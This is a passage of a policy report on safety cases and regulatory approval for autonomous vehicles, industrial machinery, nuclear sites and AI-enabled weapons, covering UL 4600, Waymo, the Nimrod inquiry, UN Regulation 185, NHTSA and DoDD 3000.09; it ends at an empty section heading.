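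A vague doubt is hard to answer. In a study by Viger and colleagues, AI generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes how reviewers graded each defeater on whether it stated what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered. "Sensors may fail" would score poorly on all three. The owner could check a more specific doubt, such as "The trip's thermometer shares a power supply with the agent's, so one blown fuse could disable both."

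### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles and other moving machines that operate without human supervision. The idea for it arose in 2018, shortly after the fatal Uber accident in Tempe. The standards organisation UL published it in 2020, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition.

The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address, including risk analysis, testing, the tools used in development, the quality of data, maintenance and interactions with pedestrians. It does not tell a company how to build a car or which sensors to use. Each requirement has prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Koopman,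 the lead technical contributor, calls these the "Did you think of that?" items. A company may leave out those that don't apply to its machine.

These lists help because no one person can think of every hazard. They are not exhaustive, and UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that "safe" under the standard means that the risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so whoever writes the case decides what counts as safe. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting very different death rates. The lack of a fixed risk limit makes the standard usable for many kinds of machine, but it means somebody else has to set one.

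UL 4600 also leaves out how well a person supervises the machine, so it would not have covered the inattentive operator in Uber's test car. The standard doesn't cover the reactor because the reactor doesn't move, but the reactor's owner could compile a similar list of prompts from past chemical accidents.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published papers on the method behind its safety case, but they do not include the case itself. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the hazards into failures of the car's equipment, bad driving, and mistakes in running the service, such as poor maintenance. For each method of testing, Waymo sets a criterion and argues that it is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

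In collision avoidance, for example, Waymo tests how its software responds to dangerous situations that other road users create. The software must do at least as well as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Waymo then has to defend both its choice of that driver and the quality of the tests. This method covers only conflicts that someone else starts while the car is working properly, so Waymo needs other methods for the rest.

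Waymo sets out its safety case in tables that list each argument with its evidence, its limitations, and the alternatives Waymo rejected and why. It included the limitations and alternatives partly in response to Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, who argues that safety cases encourage people to look for support and overlook contrary evidence. A team that did not develop the testing methods writes the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

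*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that form the main branches of Waymo's safety case. They include cybersecurity, predicted crash rates, obeying traffic law, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and blocking traffic. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. Waymo does not use a formula to combine the twelve results, because it considers a full numerical total of the risk unachievable at present. The paper omits the targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo assesses but not what results it requires.

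Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard. According to Waymo, they examined how the company produces and manages its safety case, which is useful but different from an outsider checking whether the evidence justifies putting the cars on the road.

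TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. Two months later, a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on a remote worker's wrong advice. The incident is a rebutting defeater for any claim that Waymo's cars always reject unsafe advice. It does not prove that the audit was careless, because a company can follow good procedures and still have a car that acts on wrong advice.

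### The Nimrod and other objections

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which missed the danger. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that the crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and that few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although nobody had properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one.

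The people involved assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Owners of AI agents could easily make the same mistake after a few years without an accident.

Yet the review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. A new name will not help much if the writers still start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false, is a better remedy. The reactor's owner could assign a separate team to argue that the plant will have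 more than one runaway per 100,000 years. Writing the case alongside the design also helps, because a defect is cheaper to fix on a drawing than in a finished plant.

Another criticism is that confidence figures can look more exact than they are. If the owner is 95 per cent confident in each of the five reactor claims, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how the doubts are related. Small doubts can also change the expected frequency of runaways substantially, and nobody can measure whether such a doubt should be 1 or 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that runaways are eleven times as frequent raises their expected frequency by half, while a 1 per cent chance raises it by only a tenth.

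*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the fraction of defeaters, or doubts about the case, that have been resolved. This score doesn't show how serious the remaining doubts are. A case with nine out of ten resolved sounds strong, but the tenth might be about the shared thermometer. Numbers are still useful for testing how much the result depends on each assumption. If one doubt could change the result, the owner should remove that doubt, for example by buying another thermometer, instead of arguing about its probability.

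Assessors may also depend on the company they are judging. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows that person to be an employee. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by Koopman, one of the standard's main contributors, explains that this assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The company need not publish the case. Insiders understand the system better, but Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside assessor as well. Hiring an outsider is not enough, though. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An assessor needs access to the raw evidence, enough expertise to challenge it, and a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict.

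No study appears to have measured whether safety cases reduce accidents. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and governments tend to introduce safety cases together with other reforms. After the Nimrod Review, for example, Britain also created an independent military aviation regulator, so nobody could credit a later fall in accidents to better safety cases alone. The argument for safety cases is that they can expose gaps like the forgotten cooling pump, but how well they do this depends on how thoroughly people look.

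### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with little time should begin with the assumptions, since a false one can undermine any number of good test results.

| Question to ask | Evidence to demand | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim, and for which operating domain? | A risk limit, with the conditions in which it applies | "The system is safe", with no stated use |
| Which assumption matters most? | The risk calculation repeated with that assumption false | Failure rates multiplied together without proof of independence |
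| Would the evidence look different if the claim were false? | Failed tests as well as passes, and tests designed to cause failure | Only successes, or a long record with little exposure to the hazard |
| Does the evidence concern this version and this site? | Software versions, dates and test conditions | Results from an earlier version or another plant, with no explanation of why they apply |
| How much does safety depend on the agent or its supervisor? | The agent's error rate from independent instruments; measured human response times | "The operator will intervene", with no time given |
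| What doubts remain, and who accepted them? | A dated record with reasons and names | No doubts at all, or open doubts with no estimate of their effect |
| Who wrote the case, and who tried to break it? | Interviews with operators; the assessor's contract and full findings | Operators who have never seen it; an audit of procedures alone |
| What has changed since the last review? | Revisions after each update, incident and near miss | A case finished after the decision to deploy and untouched since |

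## Getting vehicles and industrial machinery approved

Whether a company needs outside approval before releasing a machine depends on the country and the kind of machine. Where it doesn't, the company alone decides whether the machine is ready, even if it has written a careful safety case and paid an outsider to look for flaws in it. In the European Union and Japan, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car. In the United States, the carmaker certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator acts afterwards if something is wrong, usually through a recall.

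### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving. It adopted identical rules in two votes because countries belong to two different agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The first vote produced UN Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. These countries include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The second vote produced a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into law. Regulation 185 should take effect in late January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs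 (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

A manufacturer has to satisfy the approval authority on five points:

- It has an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation, duties and procedures that keep the product safe throughout its life.
- Its safety case shows that the vehicle drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person.
- It has tested the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and can show that its simulator is credible.
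- The vehicle records safety-relevant data that officials can examine.
- After release, the company will monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

The rules set few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's chairs told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This suits software that can meet more situations than anyone could list, but it makes approval depend heavily on how hard the authority questions the manufacturer.

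Mutual recognition makes that dependence more serious. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a meeting in January at which Switzerland asked whether the requirements for authorities' expertise also apply to those that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. A carmaker could therefore apply to whichever qualified authority is least rigorous, then use that approval to sell the car in other countries.

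The rules will probably change. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission suggested additions in October, including an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful to Cruise, which had the same fault in 950 vehicles.

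### Self-certification in the United States

The American regulator, NHTSA, writes the standards and investigates certified vehicles that appear not to comply, but no official has to examine a vehicle before it goes on sale.

This system needs tests with clear results. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg News that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). A stopping-distance test gives that certainty, but a safety case does not, because two competent assessors can read the same argument and disagree. The UN approach therefore fits American law badly, even though the United States supported the global rules.

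The system also depends on learning about problems quickly. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. If every car in a fleet has the same fault, a delay that long leaves all of them on the road with it.

No federal standard yet covers how well an automated car must drive. NHTSA asked for ideas in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Its *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP, 2024) proposed a voluntary scheme in which companies would have reported data and undergone independent assessment, and could have gained exemptions from some standards in return.

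NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary scheme, on 26 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency had concluded that few companies would take part. A carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most companies. The National Safety Council wanted the scheme to be compulsory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on unpredictable public roads. Low expected participation was at least as good a reason to make the scheme compulsory as to withdraw it.

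NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them. Morrison wants the requirements to be final before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. The consortium would run until about mid-2029, so NHTSA will have to write its tests before the consortium finishes or miss Morrison's target.

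The tests follow incidents in which driverless cars sped through roadworks, passed school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. Fixed tests would catch some of these failures, but companies can train their software for any test they know about. A simple school-bus test would also have missed the error in Austin, because the Waymo car there stopped for the bus before a remote worker gave it wrong advice.

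### Cars without pedals

NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers. Its brake standard requires a foot pedal, and in June 2026 the agency proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but testers would measure them from the moment the software sends its braking command instead of the moment a foot presses the pedal.

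The proposed test assesses the brakes fairly, but it does not show whether the software brakes in time. The Cruise taxi travelled about 14 feet before its software commanded braking for the woman in its lane, and the test would start only after that point. The planned behaviour tests would have to cover this delay.

NHTSA has announced work on eight sets of rule changes, including those on mirrors, wipers and lights, and says the existing standards apply until it finishes. The UN forum dealt with the same problem in one session by amending about 90 regulations, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

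Without waiting for the changes, Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat taxis that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification, covering nearly 1,000 vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs*, 2026). WardsAuto reports that Tesla had told the agency the Cybercab meets every federal standard. NHTSA wants to know how far that claim depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. The audit covers equipment and paperwork, so it will not establish how safely the Cybercab drives.

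A similar case took NHTSA 29 months to settle. According to the agency's *AQ23001 Close Resume* (2025), Zoox certified its own taxi, which has no driving controls, in July 2022. NHTSA opened an audit in March 2023, inspected two vehicles and found several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for an exemption, and NHTSA closed the audit in August 2025. An equally long audit of the Cybercab would end in early 2029, when the rules in dispute may no longer exist. NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding on the Cybercab since September.

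In July 2026, Zoox received a second exemption, which lets it deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year commercially for two years. Under a condition of the exemption, NHTSA issues "operational authorizations" that it can expand as Zoox's technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). This resembles approval before release, but NHTSA can impose it only because Zoox's taxi breaks equipment rules. A driverless taxi with a steering wheel and pedals needs no exemption, however well or badly it drives. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has removed the rules on manual controls. It would then be unable to impose such conditions on companies like Zoox, and the planned tests of driving behaviour may not yet be in force.

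### What Congress has proposed

The main bill on automated cars is the SELF DRIVE Act. Its substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would require a safety case for every version of the driving software. The table compares that text with the UN rules.

| | UN Regulation 185 | SELF DRIVE Act, February 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
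| Who reads the safety case | An approval authority, before sale | Possibly no official, though NHTSA may ask for it |
| Required level of safety | At least that of a competent and careful driver | The vehicle "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
| Safety management system | Compulsory, with an audit | Optional part of the safety case |
| Testing | Simulation, track and road | The manufacturer chooses its methods and pass marks and explains them |
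| After release | Monitoring and reports of significant safety events | Reports of crashes and of miles driven each quarter |

The bill's requirement to report mileage would be an improvement, since only Waymo now reports it voluntarily. It would also allow cars without manual controls if a passenger can order the car to stop safely and then get out.

The safety case requirement is weaker than it first appears, because the bill would not require anyone to judge whether the hazard analysis is any good before the car goes on sale. The manufacturer would certify that it had completed the safety case, and NHTSA could set objective rules for what it contains. An inspector could then easily check that a hazard analysis is present.

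A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually. One dispute is over the bill's override of state laws on automated vehicles, described in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Companies want one set of national rules, but Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the bill's claim of federal authority broad and unnecessary.

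For now, states and cities provide much of the control that the federal system lacks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the dragging accident. On 12 November 2026, a council committee in Washington, D.C., killed a bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Different rules in every state are a nuisance for a company that makes one model of car, but overriding them before a working federal check exists would reduce control.

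Driverless lorries have had more support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transport bill that, despite the article's title, had passed only a committee, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would require manufacturers to show in a safety case that a driverless lorry or bus is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and would require a person on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. By late June the bill had stalled over other matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026). Neither bill appears to have reached a vote of the full House by early December.

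### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is in control. Services with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime, so Cruise's silence about the dragging would have been much riskier for the company under this law. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

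China also approves vehicles before release. In December 2025, its industry ministry announced the first two approvals for cars that drive themselves in set conditions. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. In January 2026, a Chinese delegate told the UN drafting group that China's regulation builds on the global template but adds more detailed provisions.

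### Machinery in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines such as factory robots and forklifts, as well as safety components that companies sell separately. Manufacturers can check most machinery themselves. European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need an assessment by a third party. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two involve machine learning:

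- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions;
- machinery with such systems built in, where the third party assesses only those systems.

Whether a learning system needs third-party assessment therefore depends on whether it performs a safety function. Suppose a neural network chooses every movement of a factory robot, but the robot works inside a fence and an ordinary switch stops it when someone opens the gate. The network performs no safety function, so it needs no third-party assessment. If the manufacturer removes the fence and uses a second network to detect people and stop the robot, that second network may need assessment.

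By the same reasoning, the reactor agent would not need a third-party assessment even if the reactor counted as machinery, because the trip and the relief valve perform the safety functions. This is sensible if the safeguards are independent of the agent. But no outside assessor would have to check that they are, for example by checking whether the agent and the trip share a thermometer.

The phrase "self-evolving" is also unclear. It clearly covers a system that keeps learning in service, but manufacturers could argue that a network stops evolving when its training ends. On that reading, most of the networks now in use would not need third-party assessment.

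The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements for AI safety components in machinery, such as rules on data quality, risk management and human oversight. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that the Act's technical requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, and that the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they meet the Machinery Regulation.

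Manufacturers had complained of duplication. The maker of a forklift that brakes for pedestrians might have needed one assessment of the braking AI under the AI Act and another of the whole forklift under the Machinery Regulation, and officials might have interpreted similar requirements differently. A single assessment could also be better for safety, because how early the AI must detect a person depends on the forklift's speed, load and brakes, which a machinery assessor has to examine anyway.

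The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that workers have lost binding protection. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

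The immediate loss is smaller than it appears, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The requirements now apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, so machinery manufacturers would have had no such duties before then anyway. The Machinery Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions. Manufacturers have to keep this data for a year, but only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the forklift driver might never see it.

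The unions' worry about 2028 is better founded. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's requirements would have started automatically. Now they depend on a text that the Commission has yet to write, and if that text is late or weak, nothing else will take its place. The unions also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a "safety component", which could exclude the forklift's braking system.

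### Industrial robots

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with machinery law by following technical standards. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the standards body ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and any fences. The new edition specifies in more detail which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and includes guidance on contact between robots and people that ISO used to publish separately.

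The revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because no robot is safe to work beside in every use. For example, an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous with a knife. The company that installs the robot has to assess each application.

This approach can work for a robot controlled by a neural network, provided that a separate safety controller limits speed and force whatever the network commands. It works less well when the robot's tasks keep changing. An installer can assess the risks of moving one kind of car part, but a robot with a vision-language-action model might get a new instruction every hour. Limits on speed and force would not stop it from pouring the wrong chemical into a tank. The owner has to restrict the robot to a list of assessed tasks, which gives up some of the model's flexibility.

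ISO has started a separate standard for walking robots and other industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

### Nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators control each site as well as the equipment on it. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must justify any change that could affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must agree to the most significant changes before they go ahead. The operator's case is for a particular plant, including its safeguards and staff.

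ONR has been preparing for AI since 2020. It helped fund a trial in which researchers wrote example safety cases for AI systems, and in 2024 it published a joint paper on AI with the American and Canadian regulators. It also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report that offers advice but does not set ONR policy.

Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself, including the monitors, the operators and the effects of a failure. Its reasoning is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards, but this is not independent support because Bloomfield co-founded the firm. Adelard also considers that it would be infeasible in most cases to justify systems that keep learning in service, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. AI that helps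 with design or maintenance may be easier to accept, since people can check its output before relying on it.

Operators may also buy AI-written software without meaning to. Adelard expects ready-made industrial products to contain more and more code from language models, so an operator that bans AI from its control room could still buy a pump controller that a model programmed.

Site-by-site approval is slow, but it would suit the reactor agent. If 50 plants used the same agent, a single product approval could let its supplier update all of them on the same day. Under rules like ONR's, each owner would first have to show that the new version is safe with their plant's trip, thermometers and chemistry. Most of that work would be repetitive, but a mistake in the update would be less likely to reach all 50 plants before somebody noticed.

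## Reviewing and approving weapons

Armed forces approve their own weapons without needing a certificate from an outside regulator, and they usually keep the test results secret. The checks come from the military's own rules and lawyers. In the United States, how strict these checks are depends mainly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

### Who selects the target

Some military AI only suggests targets. Maven, which Palantir supplies to US forces, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to mark possible targets. People choose which ones to attack, and a separate aircraft or missile carries out the attack.

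Some AI systems guide a munition to a target that a person chose. Ukrainian pilots fly small attack drones that work this way. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and image-recognition software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun can select targets itself. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds incoming missiles by radar, works out which ones threaten the ship and fires. Israel's Harpy drone, an attack weapon, also selects its own targets. It circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the transmitter. Both designs are more than 30 years old, and neither needs a neural network to be autonomous.

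The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent to destroy any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

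A homing missile that finds its target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The classification therefore depends on how crews use a weapon as well as how it works.

The table applies the directive to four systems, supposing that the United States were developing each of them now.

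| System | Who selects the target | Class under the directive | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that suggests targets | A person, from options the software presents | Probably outside the directive, unless the software is part of a weapon system | No |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked | A person | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while the crew can stop it | The gun | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No |
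| Drone that hunts for radars | The drone | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

### The American procedure

A weapon that needs senior review goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials examine the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also check that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, that there are adequate test plans, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
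2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. They look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and confirm that they can reprogram the weapon quickly.
3. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They now need evidence from tests instead of plans. They also check the crew's training, the controls, the arrangements for monitoring and the final legal review.
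4. After later changes, engineers test whether the safety features still work. The weapon needs two new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

Three kinds of weapons do not need the senior reviews: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles; and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. All three still need testing and legal review.

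The ship's gun from earlier sections would be exempt. This is reasonable, since missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each shot and the gun's job is narrow. But "supervised" means that the crew can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If the gun opens fire at a missile two kilometres away that is closing at 300 metres per second, the crew has less than seven seconds before impact. In practice, the crew supervises the gun mainly by deciding when to switch it on. The exemption also covers weapons like the Patriot batteries that, while defending against missiles under supervision in 2003, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews.

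The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this power and the lack of transparency. After a waiver, the service must still test the weapon and review its legality, but senior officials do not check that it has done so.

The directive requires the services to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to target, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no maximum error rate, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

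### Appropriate human judgment

Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Harvard clinic points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that this phrase had never appeared in the department's policy.

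One argument for the vague wording is that weapons allow different degrees of human control. A drone pilot can look at each vehicle before attacking it, while the crew of a ship's gun can only decide when and where to let it fire, so a rule strict enough for the drone would make the gun useless. But the vague wording also gives reviewers no specific requirement on which to fail a weapon.

To test how much judgement crews exercise when they switch on an automatic gun, a navy could show them recordings of 100 radar tracks and ask which ones the gun would fire at. Crews who often predict wrongly are not exercising much judgement. A test like this might have revealed in training the misunderstanding that led to the second Patriot shootdown.

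### What has changed since 2025

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in July 2026, that its definitions needed an update. No waiver appears to be public, though a waiver for a secret weapon might well stay secret.

The organisations that apply the directive have changed more. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing and approves test plans for major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said the aim was to remove redundant work. But with fewer independent testers, the office can examine fewer programmes, and the services that want the weapons will have to do more of the checking.

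Hegseth has also reorganised how the Pentagon buys and uses autonomous systems, to speed up both. In July 2026 he created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. A November memo was meant to speed up the approval of weapons that can destroy drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. By early December, the Pentagon had set deadlines for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

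Soldiers under attack from drones have a strong claim to faster approval of counter-drone weapons. But many of these weapons would already be exempt from senior review, because they defend bases and vehicles and target equipment rather than people. The Pentagon could save time on the exempt weapons only in purchasing, testing or legal review, and shortening the tests would weaken the main check they still get.

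### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons. While a state is studying, developing or acquiring a weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the directive requires legal reviews as a matter of American policy.

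A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one treaty bans lasers designed to blind people. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether crews can direct it at a specific military target. A weapon that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction is unlawful, however carefully a commander uses it.

Most autonomous weapons would pass or fail a review depending on how and where they are used. The ship's gun may be lawful on the open sea but unlawful beside a busy airport, so a useful review has to set conditions on its use, much like an operating domain. Either the gun's software or the crew must then ensure that those conditions are met.

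The main weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the reviews, and states need not publish them. The review also takes place before the weapon is used, so the commander must still decide at the time whether a particular attack is lawful.

### Turning the law of war into tests

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. For the ship's gun, engineers can turn much of this into measurements, because missiles and airliners differ in speed, height and size. This is harder with people, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his animals. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected, and a civilian loses protection while he takes part in the fighting. These differences depend on what people are doing and why, so a photograph may not show whether someone is a lawful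 target. Lawyers may also disagree about some cases, which leaves engineers without a correct label for scoring the weapon.

A good test score can also mislead when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose an AI system recognises 99 per cent of fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians as fighters. In a test with 100 of each, it marks 99 fighters and one civilian. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it marks 99 fighters and 100 civilians. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but about half of the people it marks in the town are civilians.

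Proportionality is even harder to test. The treaty prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may matter greatly the day before an enemy column crosses it and hardly at all the day after. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and commanders may reasonably disagree about the same case.

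Engineers can test some of the facts that judgement relies on, such as how accurately software estimates the number of people in a building. They can also test whether a weapon stays within limits the commander has set, for example by not attacking when it detects anyone within 100 metres of the target. But the commander's judgement can become outdated while the weapon is in the air. If a drone searches for six hours, people may arrive in that time. A shorter time limit reduces this problem, which is one reason the directive's limits on time and area are more useful than its phrase about human judgement.

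### Enemies, retraining and secrecy

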